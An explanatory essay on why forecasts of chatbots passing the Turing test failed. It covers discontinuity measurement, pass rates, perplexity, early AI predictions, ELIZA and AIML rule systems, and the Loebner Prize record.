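# What the history of failed chatbot forecasts teaches about anticipating discontinuous capability gains

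## The question and the terms it needs

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in text. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether people who exchanged messages with them could tell them from humans, and people have been forecasting when a machine would succeed ever since. Judges tested chatbots in an annual contest, the Loebner Prize, from 1991 to 2019, but nobody claimed its main prizes. By 2025, judges who had to pick the human from a pair made up of a person and a chatbot chose OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 73% of the time, according to *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

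In the years between, many specialists had concluded that the goal was far off. They may have misread good evidence, or the evidence may have been too poor to support a conclusion. The difference matters to anyone who now has to guess what machines will do next.

### Wrong, surprising, discontinuous

Accounts of this history tend to conflate three claims: that the forecasts were wrong, that the result was a surprise, and that progress was discontinuous. Any one of them can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a post office uses machines to read handwritten addresses. The machines read 40% of addresses correctly in 2000, and the figure rises by two percentage points a year, to 56% in 2008 and 60% in 2010.

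Suppose a salesman had promised 90% by 2010, and nobody at the post office had believed him. His forecast was wrong, but the trend continued without a break.

In another version of this example, there is no salesman and nobody makes a forecast. The public never sees the yearly figures and has a vague idea that machines cannot read handwriting. When a newspaper prints the 60% figure in 2010, its readers are greatly surprised, although no forecast has failed and the pace of improvement has not changed.

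Or suppose that in 2008 the engineers announce a new scanner that will raise the score to 90% in 2010. Everyone believes them, and it does. The machines gain 34 points in two years, which would have taken seventeen years at the old rate, so progress is discontinuous. The other two claims are false, because the forecast was right and nobody was surprised.

Unlike surprise, which depends on who was watching and what they believed, a discontinuity depends on a measure and its past values. Two people with the same records can therefore at least use numbers to argue about whether one occurred.

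### Counting the years

The numbers come from a method in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts last revised substantially in 2020. The group wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead of their own history, as a guide to whether AI might. Its researchers take a measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and collect dated record values. They treat the past as a straight line or an exponential curve and work out a yearly rate of progress. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, that rate is the average between the first and last points of whatever stretch they judge relevant, rather than a line of best fit. Then they ask how early the new value came:

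discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

In the group's example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation works with logarithms. Because the method subtracts elapsed time, catching up to the old trend does not count as a discontinuity. If a measure stays flat for a century and then jumps by the amount expected over that century, the discontinuity is zero.

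AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It also calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. This test matters because many trends are noisy or have few data points, so new values often depart from unreliable trend lines.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 discontinuities of ten years or more across 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, and only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missiles, and a ceramic superconductor of 1987.

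About a third of the trends on this list contained a large, robust discontinuity, but the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one, and they describe their figure as an upper bound on the base rate. *A prior for technological discontinuities* later put the rate at about 4 technologies in 50, with a warning that even this may be too high. An advance's fame is also a poor guide to whether it caused a large discontinuity. Penicillin, for example, did not put the fall in American syphilis deaths ten years ahead of its earlier trend. Neither of the two AI trends in the collection contained a large, robust discontinuity. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the neural network that became known for labelling photographs in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

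The answer also depends on the measure and the assumed past trend, so a claim of discontinuity is hard to use unless it states both. Nuclear weapons were some 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts could not show that they were any advance in cost-effectiveness. The first Atlantic telegraph made short messages much faster, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace notes that anyone with more than about 1,400 words to send would have done better to use a ship. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if it had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve.

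The method divides by the past rate of progress, so a nearly flat past gives an enormous answer. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* acknowledges that, in the limit, a measure that goes from zero to anything has made infinitely many years of progress in one step. Its example is the number of scooters of a particular brand on the first day of production. If scores in a chatbot contest had risen by a tenth of a point a year and then jumped by 40 points, the formula would return about 400 years. That figure could reflect a real leap in the chatbots' abilities, but it could equally reflect a contest that had been unable to register their earlier improvement.

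The history of superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, shows that surprise and discontinuity don't always occur together. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconduction at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. The discovery won a Nobel Prize, but Grace judges that it was surprising mostly for theoretical reasons, since it was not radically above the temperature trend. Her group puts it 26 years ahead. The 140-year jump came a year later, from a related ceramic that superconducted at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, when physicists already knew that such materials existed.

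### Turing tests and pass rates

In a Turing test, a judge has a text conversation and then says whether the partner is a human or a machine. In Turing's 1950 version, the judge exchanges messages with a human and a machine at the same time and has to say which is which. In 1952, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), he suggested a jury facing a single contestant, who might be either. Researchers call the first format three-party and the second two-party, though modern two-party tests usually have one judge instead of a jury.

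The pass rate is the share of conversations in which judges take the machine for the human. Its meaning differs slightly between the two formats. In a two-party test, the judge compares the partner with a mental picture of how people talk, and can call everybody human or everybody a machine. Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a two-party test with 500 people recruited online and a five-minute limit, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. GPT-4 had a pass rate of 54%. The real humans were judged human in only 67% of conversations, probably because judges who expect good machines start to suspect people. So a machine can have a pass rate above 50% in this format and still be judged human less often than real people are.

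In a three-party test, the judge sees both partners on the screen and must choose which one is human. The rates at which judges choose the person and the machine add up to 100%, so judges cannot tell a machine from a person if they choose it 50% of the time. This test is generally the harder one for a machine to pass. Jones and Bergen cite earlier three-party experiments in which judges spotted older language models more than 90% of the time.

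Some writers use 30% as the pass mark, a number they take from a prediction Turing made in 1950. It isn't clear that he meant it as a definition of success, and Jones and Bergen prefer 50%, the rate at which judges do no better than chance. But inattentive judges who guessed at random would also produce a rate of 50%. Jones and Bergen therefore also had some judges talk to ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that matches the user's words to handwritten patterns and replies. Those judges took ELIZA for a human in 22% of conversations, well below chance, so they were able to tell a weak chatbot from a person.

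### Perplexity

GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are language models, which are neural networks whose basic training consists of predicting the next piece of text. Given "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", such a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, high for "blue" and very low for "refrigerator". Researchers can therefore measure progress without a judge or a conversation, by checking how much probability the model gave to the words that actually came next in real text it has not seen.

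The usual form of this score is perplexity. For a text of N words, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as

perplexity = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N)

where P is the probability the model gives to the whole text. The exponent turns the result into a per-word figure, so that long and short texts are comparable. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

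The worked example uses a toy language with three words, red, green and blue, and the test text "red red red red blue". Model A always gives the three words equal probability. Model B has learned to give red a probability of 80% and the other two 10% each.

Model A: P = (1/3)⁵, so perplexity = ((1/3)⁵)^(−1/5) = 3

Model B: P = 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096, so perplexity = 0.04096^(−1/5) ≈ 1.89

Model A's uncertainty at each step equals that of a choice among three equally likely words, and Model B's equals that of a choice among slightly fewer than two. Perplexities on real text are much larger. Jurafsky and Martin report three simple predictors, built by counting word sequences in 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. The one that used only word frequency had a perplexity of 962 on new articles. Using the previous word as well lowered this to 170, and using the previous two words lowered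 it to 109.

Perplexity comparisons are fair only between models that have the same vocabulary and were not trained on the test text. A larger limitation, also acknowledged in the textbook, is that lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on useful tasks but does not guarantee it. Even with a perfectly smooth perplexity curve, a forecaster would still have had to work out the perplexity at which a model starts to sound like a person.

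### Threshold and graded measures

Perplexity is a graded measure, which means it can register small gains. A threshold measure gives credit only when a whole task succeeds. A clear example is exact match, which *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) defines as the proportion of a model's answers that are identical to the reference answer. Under this measure, an answer with one wrong character gets no credit.

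Suppose a model writes ten-digit answers and its errors on the digits are independent. As its accuracy on each digit rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, its exact-match score, the share of answers with every digit correct, rises from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. The score barely moves at first and then climbs steeply, even though per-digit accuracy improves in equal steps.

The same thing happens outside computing. Aeroplanes were getting faster from 1903, but for years none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic, so their gains in speed didn't affect the record for Atlantic crossings. When a plane had the range, in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, and Grace argues that someone following rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted it. Tracking trends in the underlying quantities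 can make a discontinuity foreseeable.

Researchers dispute how much of the apparent suddenness in language models comes from threshold scoring. Some abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, seem to be absent from small models and to appear abruptly in larger ones; *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the argument. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the jumps came from the choice of measure. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many symbols would have to change to correct each answer, the jump became a smooth slope. But partial credit is useful only if it tracks the ability being tested, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a fair objection to this measure. If the right answer is 9724 and the model writes 2724, only one symbol is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

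Some jumps remain even without all-or-nothing scoring. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) includes three text-writing tasks on which a jump appeared under every available scoring rule, including rules that gave partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), researchers scored multiple-choice exams by the probability the model gave to the correct option instead of marking answers right or wrong. Scores still began to improve substantially only once the model's general error in predicting text had fallen below a certain point. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition still fell into two separate clusters under a continuous error score. A threshold measure can produce a jump, but the use of one does not prove that it produced the jump observed.

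These experiments plot ability against a model's size or prediction error, while AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years, so the two methods can give different results. For example, if developers multiply their computing power tenfold in a year, an ability that improves gradually with model size can jump within that year.

Chatbot contests mostly used threshold measures. A grand prize for passing is all-or-nothing. The pass rate can take any value from 0 to 100%, but it is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts on entire conversations. A chatbot that gives itself away in its tenth reply gets the same verdict as one that does so in its second.

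## Predictions about talking machines, 1950 to 2012

### Turing's forecasts

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ play the three-party game well. An average judge would then have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He added that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

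Turing's figure of 10⁹ binary digits is about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer he was using. It was a guess based on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He did not expect speed to be a problem, because parts of existing machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

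The remaining task was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits). He wanted a faster method and suggested building a simple machine like a child's mind and teaching it. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for any of this.

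Computers had the memory Turing predicted on time, but they could not yet converse as he had forecast. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) points out that personal computers with 128 megabytes became common around 2000. In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?*, the database researcher Jim Gray (1999) wrote that computer scientists were still "some distance from passing the Turing Test". Ten years later, the best contest result that *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* could cite was from a chatbot called Elbot, which had fooled 3 judges out of 12. GPT-4.5 had comfortably met Turing's standard by 2025, in Jones and Bergen's test, so this part of the forecast came true about 25 years late, on machines with far more storage than Turing had thought necessary.

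Turing did better at predicting the method. *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) argues that today's language models vindicate him because they learn from experience, whereas he would have regarded a machine full of prepared replies as a cheat. Gonçalves also thinks that Turing meant the test as a thought experiment and never wanted anyone to recruit judges. That is hard to reconcile with Turing's 1950 paper, which says that the only really satisfactory support for the forecast would be to wait until the end of the century and do the experiment.

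Turing returned to the subject twice on BBC radio. In May 1951, in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he again named the end of the century, by which time he thought it would probably be possible to programme a machine so that people would find it "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was answering. The test would be something like an oral examination conducted by typewriter. *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952) discusses a version in which the machine has to deceive a "considerable proportion" of a jury. When the mathematician Max Newman, another member of the panel, raised the case of a contest with "no questions barred", Turing said a machine would need "at least 100 years" to stand any chance.

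The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who quotes this exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. The two dates are compatible if he thought it much easier to fool three average judges in ten for five minutes than to withstand any question Newman might ask. But the 1951 talk doesn't fit that reading well, since an oral examination is a demanding test. He may have become more cautious in the intervening eight months. The common verdict that Turing was too optimistic depends on his first two statements, since the third gave a date of 2052 at the earliest.

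### The optimists and their critics

Most of the famous predictions of the next two decades were about machines with general intelligence. Such a machine could presumably hold a conversation, but one might also learn to converse without matching people at everything else, so these predictions are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

Excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the most difficult problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" for about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later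 than the date he gave in 1962. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

Other well-known examples are weaker than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence, because Simon expected in the same passage that people would keep an advantage in some manual jobs, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. This is only a partial defense, because Simon's qualification was about which work would be economical to automate. He still claimed that machines would be technically capable of "any work".

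The most extravagant quotation of the period may be an invention. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". Darrach also called Turing "Ronald" and described a robot as able to roam the moon for months, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. The quotation is not reliable evidence of what Minsky believed, but his 1967 prediction appears in his own book and was also wrong.

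Many people were unconvinced even then. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could learn to read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" At the same event, Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple function that anyone could describe. That description fits neural networks fairly well, yet in 1963 Shannon expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two.

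In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within twenty years, but the largest group, 42%, said more than fifty, which meant after 2022.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the fullest case against the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that programs for translation, games and problem solving had advanced quickly at first and then stalled. He expected the stall to continue because people cope with ambiguity and sense what matters in a situation without working through explicit rules. Researchers mostly ignored him or misstated his arguments. Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers, but after reading the report he thought Dreyfus had been largely right, for roughly the right reasons.

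But Dreyfus was right about the limits of rule-based programming. He often wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer", which taken literally would rule out language models, since they run on digital computers. Muehlhauser notes that other passages show Dreyfus meant a computer programmed with the rule-based techniques of the day. The narrower claim he seems to have intended explains why chatbots built from handwritten rules would disappoint, and it leaves open what a machine might do if it learned from examples.

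Muehlhauser's review also suggests that over-optimism was less common than people often assume. Most early AI papers contained no forecast of how fast the field would move, and pessimists may have had less reason to publish a date. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s mainly concerned expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow commercial tasks. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against inflated expectations.

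### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Kapor predicted that none would. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if he wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

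Kapor pointed out that a judge can ask about anything in human experience, and argued that people draw on bodies, feelings and memories that a machine lacks. He could imagine a computer winning a quiz show, which rewards recall, but found it much harder to imagine one with a person's creativity. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil answered that scientists would reverse-engineer the human brain and that research was accelerating.

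The test they agreed on is much harder than the one in Turing's forecast. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours per candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The judges must not know the human candidates, even by reputation, and every candidate may invent a life story. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

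- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

A session includes at least three such trials, though the general rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. A committee settles the details, with one member for each side and a third whom those two choose. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

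Kurzweil has not been quick to claim victory. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. He rejected the result, published a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was, and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

The bet remains open in 2026, since success in short conversations does not meet its terms. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. By late 2025, the combined forecast of 525 people gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. Even if he wins, his reasoning will have been partly wrong, because developers trained language models on text rather than copying the brain. A win would also mean that Turing's estimate of a hundred years was more than twenty years too long, if a two-hour interview on any subject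 counts as "no questions barred".

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

By 2012, researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had searched the literature and collected 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that gave a date for AI with human-like abilities.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date without correcting it. He also had to decide how to treat phrases such as "during this century". The figures are therefore rough and mix forecasts of somewhat different machines.

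The predictions were often fifty years apart. Forecasters most often chose a date 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, as in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 from journalists, writers and other non-experts (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which gives little support to the popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying.

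There were reasons to expect poor forecasts of human-level AI. People develop good judgement on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and nobody had ever seen human-level AI arrive. Many forecasters also extrapolated computing power to the level of the brain. This gives a date for the hardware, but it gives a date for AI only if no new ideas are necessary, and forecasters often didn't justify that assumption.

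Experts and non-experts chose similar waiting times, but the comparison could not show that they were equally accurate, because most of the predicted dates still lay in the future. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge that the experts might have been more accurate.

The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts in a later version of the collection and found that 46 came from just three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from one writer's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only three forecasts dated from between 1971 and 1992. So in this collection, the supposed long record of failed expert forecasts rests on very few early ones.

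### What the record could support in 2012

A careful reader in 2012 could have concluded that published dates for AI had little predictive value. Armstrong and Sotala rightly took this as a reason to be much more uncertain. Many people instead reasoned that because forecasters had always been too optimistic, the next forecast probably was too.

That argument is flawed because we can tell that a forecast was too early once its date passes without success, but we can't tell that one was too late until a machine succeeds.

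Suppose that in 1960 ten people predicted when a machine would pass some conversation test, choosing 1970, 1980 and so on up to 2060, and that a machine was going to pass in 2025. In 2012 a historian would have found that five of the dates had passed and that all five forecasts were too early, a failure rate of 100%. Yet the group's median was 2015, only ten years early, and four of the ten dates were too late. The historian would have found the same five failures if the machine had been going to pass in 2500.

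The long wait ruled out the early dates, and it was some evidence that the problem was hard and that the methods of the 1960s would not solve it. But to show that a new forecast was too early, a sceptic needed evidence about the methods of 2012 and how quickly they were improving.

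## Chatbot contests, 1991 to 2023

Public contests provided the most visible evidence about chatbot methods and how fast they were improving. Most of the winners were rule-based and used the same basic method as ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote in the mid-1960s.

### How a rule-based chatbot answers

ELIZA consists of a short program that rearranges text and a separate file, called a script, that contains keywords, patterns and replies. In the best-known script, it plays a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the procedure in enough detail for a reader to work out ELIZA's replies by hand.

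1. The program reads from left to right, looking for keywords. "Well" isn't one, so on reaching the comma it discards everything before it.
2. It swaps the pronouns, so "my" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you". This leaves "your landlord is ignoring you". "My" is also a keyword, with its own list of patterns.
3. It tries those patterns in order. The first requires "your" and, somewhere after it, a word for a family member, so it fails. The second accepts "your" with any words before and after it, so it matches.
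4. It cuts the sentence where the pattern indicates. There is nothing before "your", and the piece after it is "landlord is ignoring you".
5. It takes the first reply listed under the pattern, which is "your" followed by that last piece, and prints "Your landlord is ignoring you."

If the user had complained about a mother instead of a landlord, the first pattern would have matched and ELIZA would have printed "Tell me more about your family." Each time a pattern matches, the program moves to the next reply on its list, which delays repetition. When a sentence contains several keywords, the program uses the one with the highest rank. "Everybody" outranks "I", for example, because Weizenbaum thought people who complain about everybody usually have somebody specific in mind.

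ELIZA also has a small memory. When "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in the user's sentence, the program stores a second, reworded version, such as "Earlier you said your landlord is ignoring you." If the user later types something without a keyword, like "Rent", ELIZA may print the stored sentence and appear to have connected the two. Otherwise it prints a stock remark such as "Please go on."

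*Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* treats ELIZA's patterns as simple regular expressions, the kind of search formula many text editors offer. In *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), researchers got the original code running again with the 1966 script, and the program reproduced Weizenbaum's published conversation except in two places.

Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a therapist because a therapist can plausibly act as if they know nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a boat trip and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. This did not impress Weizenbaum, because the program succeeded by hiding its lack of understanding. He thought the proper test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it heard, and ELIZA discarded nearly everything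 it received.

### From 200 rules to 220,000

ALICE, which won the Loebner Prize in 2000, 2001 and 2004, used the same approach on a larger scale. *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.*, by ALICE's creator, Richard Wallace, reports about 41,000 rules, compared with about 200 in ELIZA. Wallace designed the Artificial Intelligence Markup Language (AIML) for writing the rules, and more than 500 volunteers helped with the project.

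An AIML rule pairs a pattern with a reply. Most usefully, the reply can send a simplified version of the input back through the rules. One rule turns "Do you know who X is?" into "Who is X?", so an author needs to write only one answer about Socrates. Other rules convert "Howdy" to "Hello" or split a sentence in two and answer each half. A rule can also depend on the chatbot's own last sentence, so the chatbot can respond suitably when a user answers its question with "yes".

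Wallace's main innovation was how he chose which rules to write. The web gave him many real conversations to work from. ALICE logged inputs for which it had no specific reply, and its developers wrote answers to the most common ones first. Wallace found that the inputs roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on.

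Zipf's law helps explain why the method advanced quickly at first and then slowed. Suppose that users can type a billion different things, that their frequencies follow the law exactly, and that each rule handles one of them, starting with the most common. Then 200 rules would handle 28% of what users type, 41,000 would handle 53%, and 220,000 would handle only 60%. Going from 41,000 rules to 220,000 would raise the chance of handling ten inputs in a row, if they are independent, from 0.2% to 0.7%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real rules contain wildcards and cover many inputs each, but rule writers still have to deal with increasingly rare sentences as they add rules.

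The British programmer Steve Worswick began writing Mitsuku in AIML in 2005. By 2014 it had about 220,000 rules, according to *Winning the Loebner's* (Wilcox, 2014), by his rival Bruce Wilcox. In *How Human Can You Make a Chatbot?* (Link, 2020), an executive at Pandorabots, the company behind Mitsuku, explained that the chatbot splits "I like tea" into a fixed core, "I like", and a wildcard, "tea". It saves the wildcard so that it can later answer "What do I like?"

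Chatbots with more rules did not reliably do better in the contests. Wilcox's chatbots Suzette and Rosette each won the Loebner Prize with about 16,000 rules, while ALICE, which by Wilcox's estimate had grown to around 130,000, had not reached a Loebner final since 2010. Wilcox wrote his chatbots in his own language, ChatScript, which lets an author define a concept such as "meat" once, as a list of words, and then use it in any pattern.

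Cleverbot, an early alternative to handwritten rules, stored tens of millions of lines that people had typed to it and reused them when they seemed to fit. No one had to write its replies, but Game Developer called the result a "contradictory mash-up of random human chat", with no clear personality.

### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment with a doctorate in sociology, established his prize in 1990 because people had discussed Turing's test for decades without running it. He insisted on a contest every year, with an award, usually a few thousand dollars, for the best entry, however poor it was. Loebner reserved $25,000 for a program that judges could not distinguish from a human in text, and $100,000 for one that could also handle sound and images.

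The first contest took place in Boston on 8 November 1991. The organisers thought no program had any chance in an unrestricted test, so each contestant chose one topic and the rules forbade judges to use "trickery or guile". Stuart Shieber, a referee that day, reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that ten members of the public talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. They ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people.

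Both humans had better average ranks than any program, but five of the ten judges classified the winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, as human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so nonsensical answers fit the topic. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but the rules prohibited this. Three judges mistook a woman discussing Shakespeare for a machine, at least one of them because she seemed to know too much for a human.

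The rules and the length of the conversations changed repeatedly over the next 28 years.

| Years | Winners | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1994 | PC Therapist (1991–1993), TIPS (1994) | One topic per contestant; about 7 minutes each in 1991 |
| 1995–2002 | PC Therapist (1995), HeX (1996), Converse (1997), Albert One (1998, 1999), ALICE (2000, 2001), Ella (2002) | Any topic; about 15 minutes each in 2001 |
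| 2003 | Jabberwock | 5 minutes each |
| 2004–2007 | ALICE (2004), George (2005), Joan (2006), Ultra Hal (2007) | At least 20 minutes per human–machine pair |
| 2008–2009 | Elbot (2008), Do-Much-More (2009) | 5 minutes with a human and a machine at once |
| 2010–2018 | Suzette (2010), Rosette (2011), Chip Vivant (2012), Mitsuku (2013), Rose (2014, 2015), Mitsuku (2016–2018) | 25 minutes with a human and a machine at once |
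| 2019 | Mitsuku | Four-day public exhibition; no hidden humans |

In 2008 the contest was a three-party test. The University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008) show a split screen, with the chatbot on one side and a hidden human on the other. Elbot deceived three of the twelve judges, and two other programs deceived one judge each.

To reach the final, programs usually had to pass a separate written test. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) records the answers of eleven chatbots to the same twenty questions. The organisers gave each answer up to two points. Tutor came first with 27 points out of 40, and Mitsuku, which went on to win the final, came second with 25. Asked for the third angle of a triangle whose other angles are 90 and 30 degrees, Mitsuku answered, "Earth is the third planet," presumably because it had matched the word "third".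 But a chatbot could also score well by being plausibly evasive, as Tutor did when it got full marks for saying that it had no idea where one should look for love.

The 2019 event, the last Loebner Prize, dropped the Turing test. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) describes a public exhibition of 17 chatbots. The visitors, including schoolchildren, knew they were talking to machines.

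### Why the scores do not form a trend

Eugene Goostman, the chatbot whose supposed pass Kurzweil rejected, got its best-known results outside the Loebner Prize. In June 2012, it persuaded 29% of thirty judges at a Bletchley Park contest that it was human. At the Royal Society in June 2014, it persuaded 33% of thirty judges in five-minute conversations. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test, using the 30% mark that some people take from Turing's 1950 forecast.

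The most widely reported pass rates are 50% for PC Therapist in 1991, 25% for Elbot in 2008, and 29% and 33% for Goostman in 2012 and 2014. A modified Cleverbot also got 59% of the votes at an Indian technology festival in 2011. A forecaster would be unwise to conclude from the first set of figures that chatbots got worse after 1991, or from Cleverbot's result that the goal had already been met.

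The samples were tiny. If 3 of 12 judges are deceived, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 57%. For 5 of 10 it is 19% to 81%, and for 10 of 30 it is 17% to 53%. These ranges overlap so much that the results are compatible with no change or with a large change in either direction.

The tests also differed in difficulty. In 1991, judges had to stick to the chatbot's chosen topic and avoid trick questions. They knew that at least two of their partners were human, and equipment failures had left exactly two, so a judge who followed the instructions and mistook one of those people for a machine also had to mistake at least one machine for a person. Elbot's judges in 2008 could ask about anything and compare its answers directly with a human's, but they had only five minutes for both conversations.

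A third problem is that a chatbot's invented character can lower the judges' standards. Goostman's programmers made it a 13-year-old Ukrainian so that people would forgive its poor English and patchy knowledge. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4." Shieber traced this tactic to PARRY, an earlier program that simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling PARRY from real patients, because paranoid patients also give irrelevant answers. The pass rate may therefore rise because a programmer has thought of a better excuse, even if the program converses no better.

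The official Loebner scores don't solve these problems, because they only ranked the entrants against each other. In one final reported by VentureBeat, Mitsuku had an average rank of 1.25 and the runner-up 2.25, where 1 is best. These ranks show which chatbot the judges preferred that day, but they could have been the same even if every entrant had become twice as good since the previous year.

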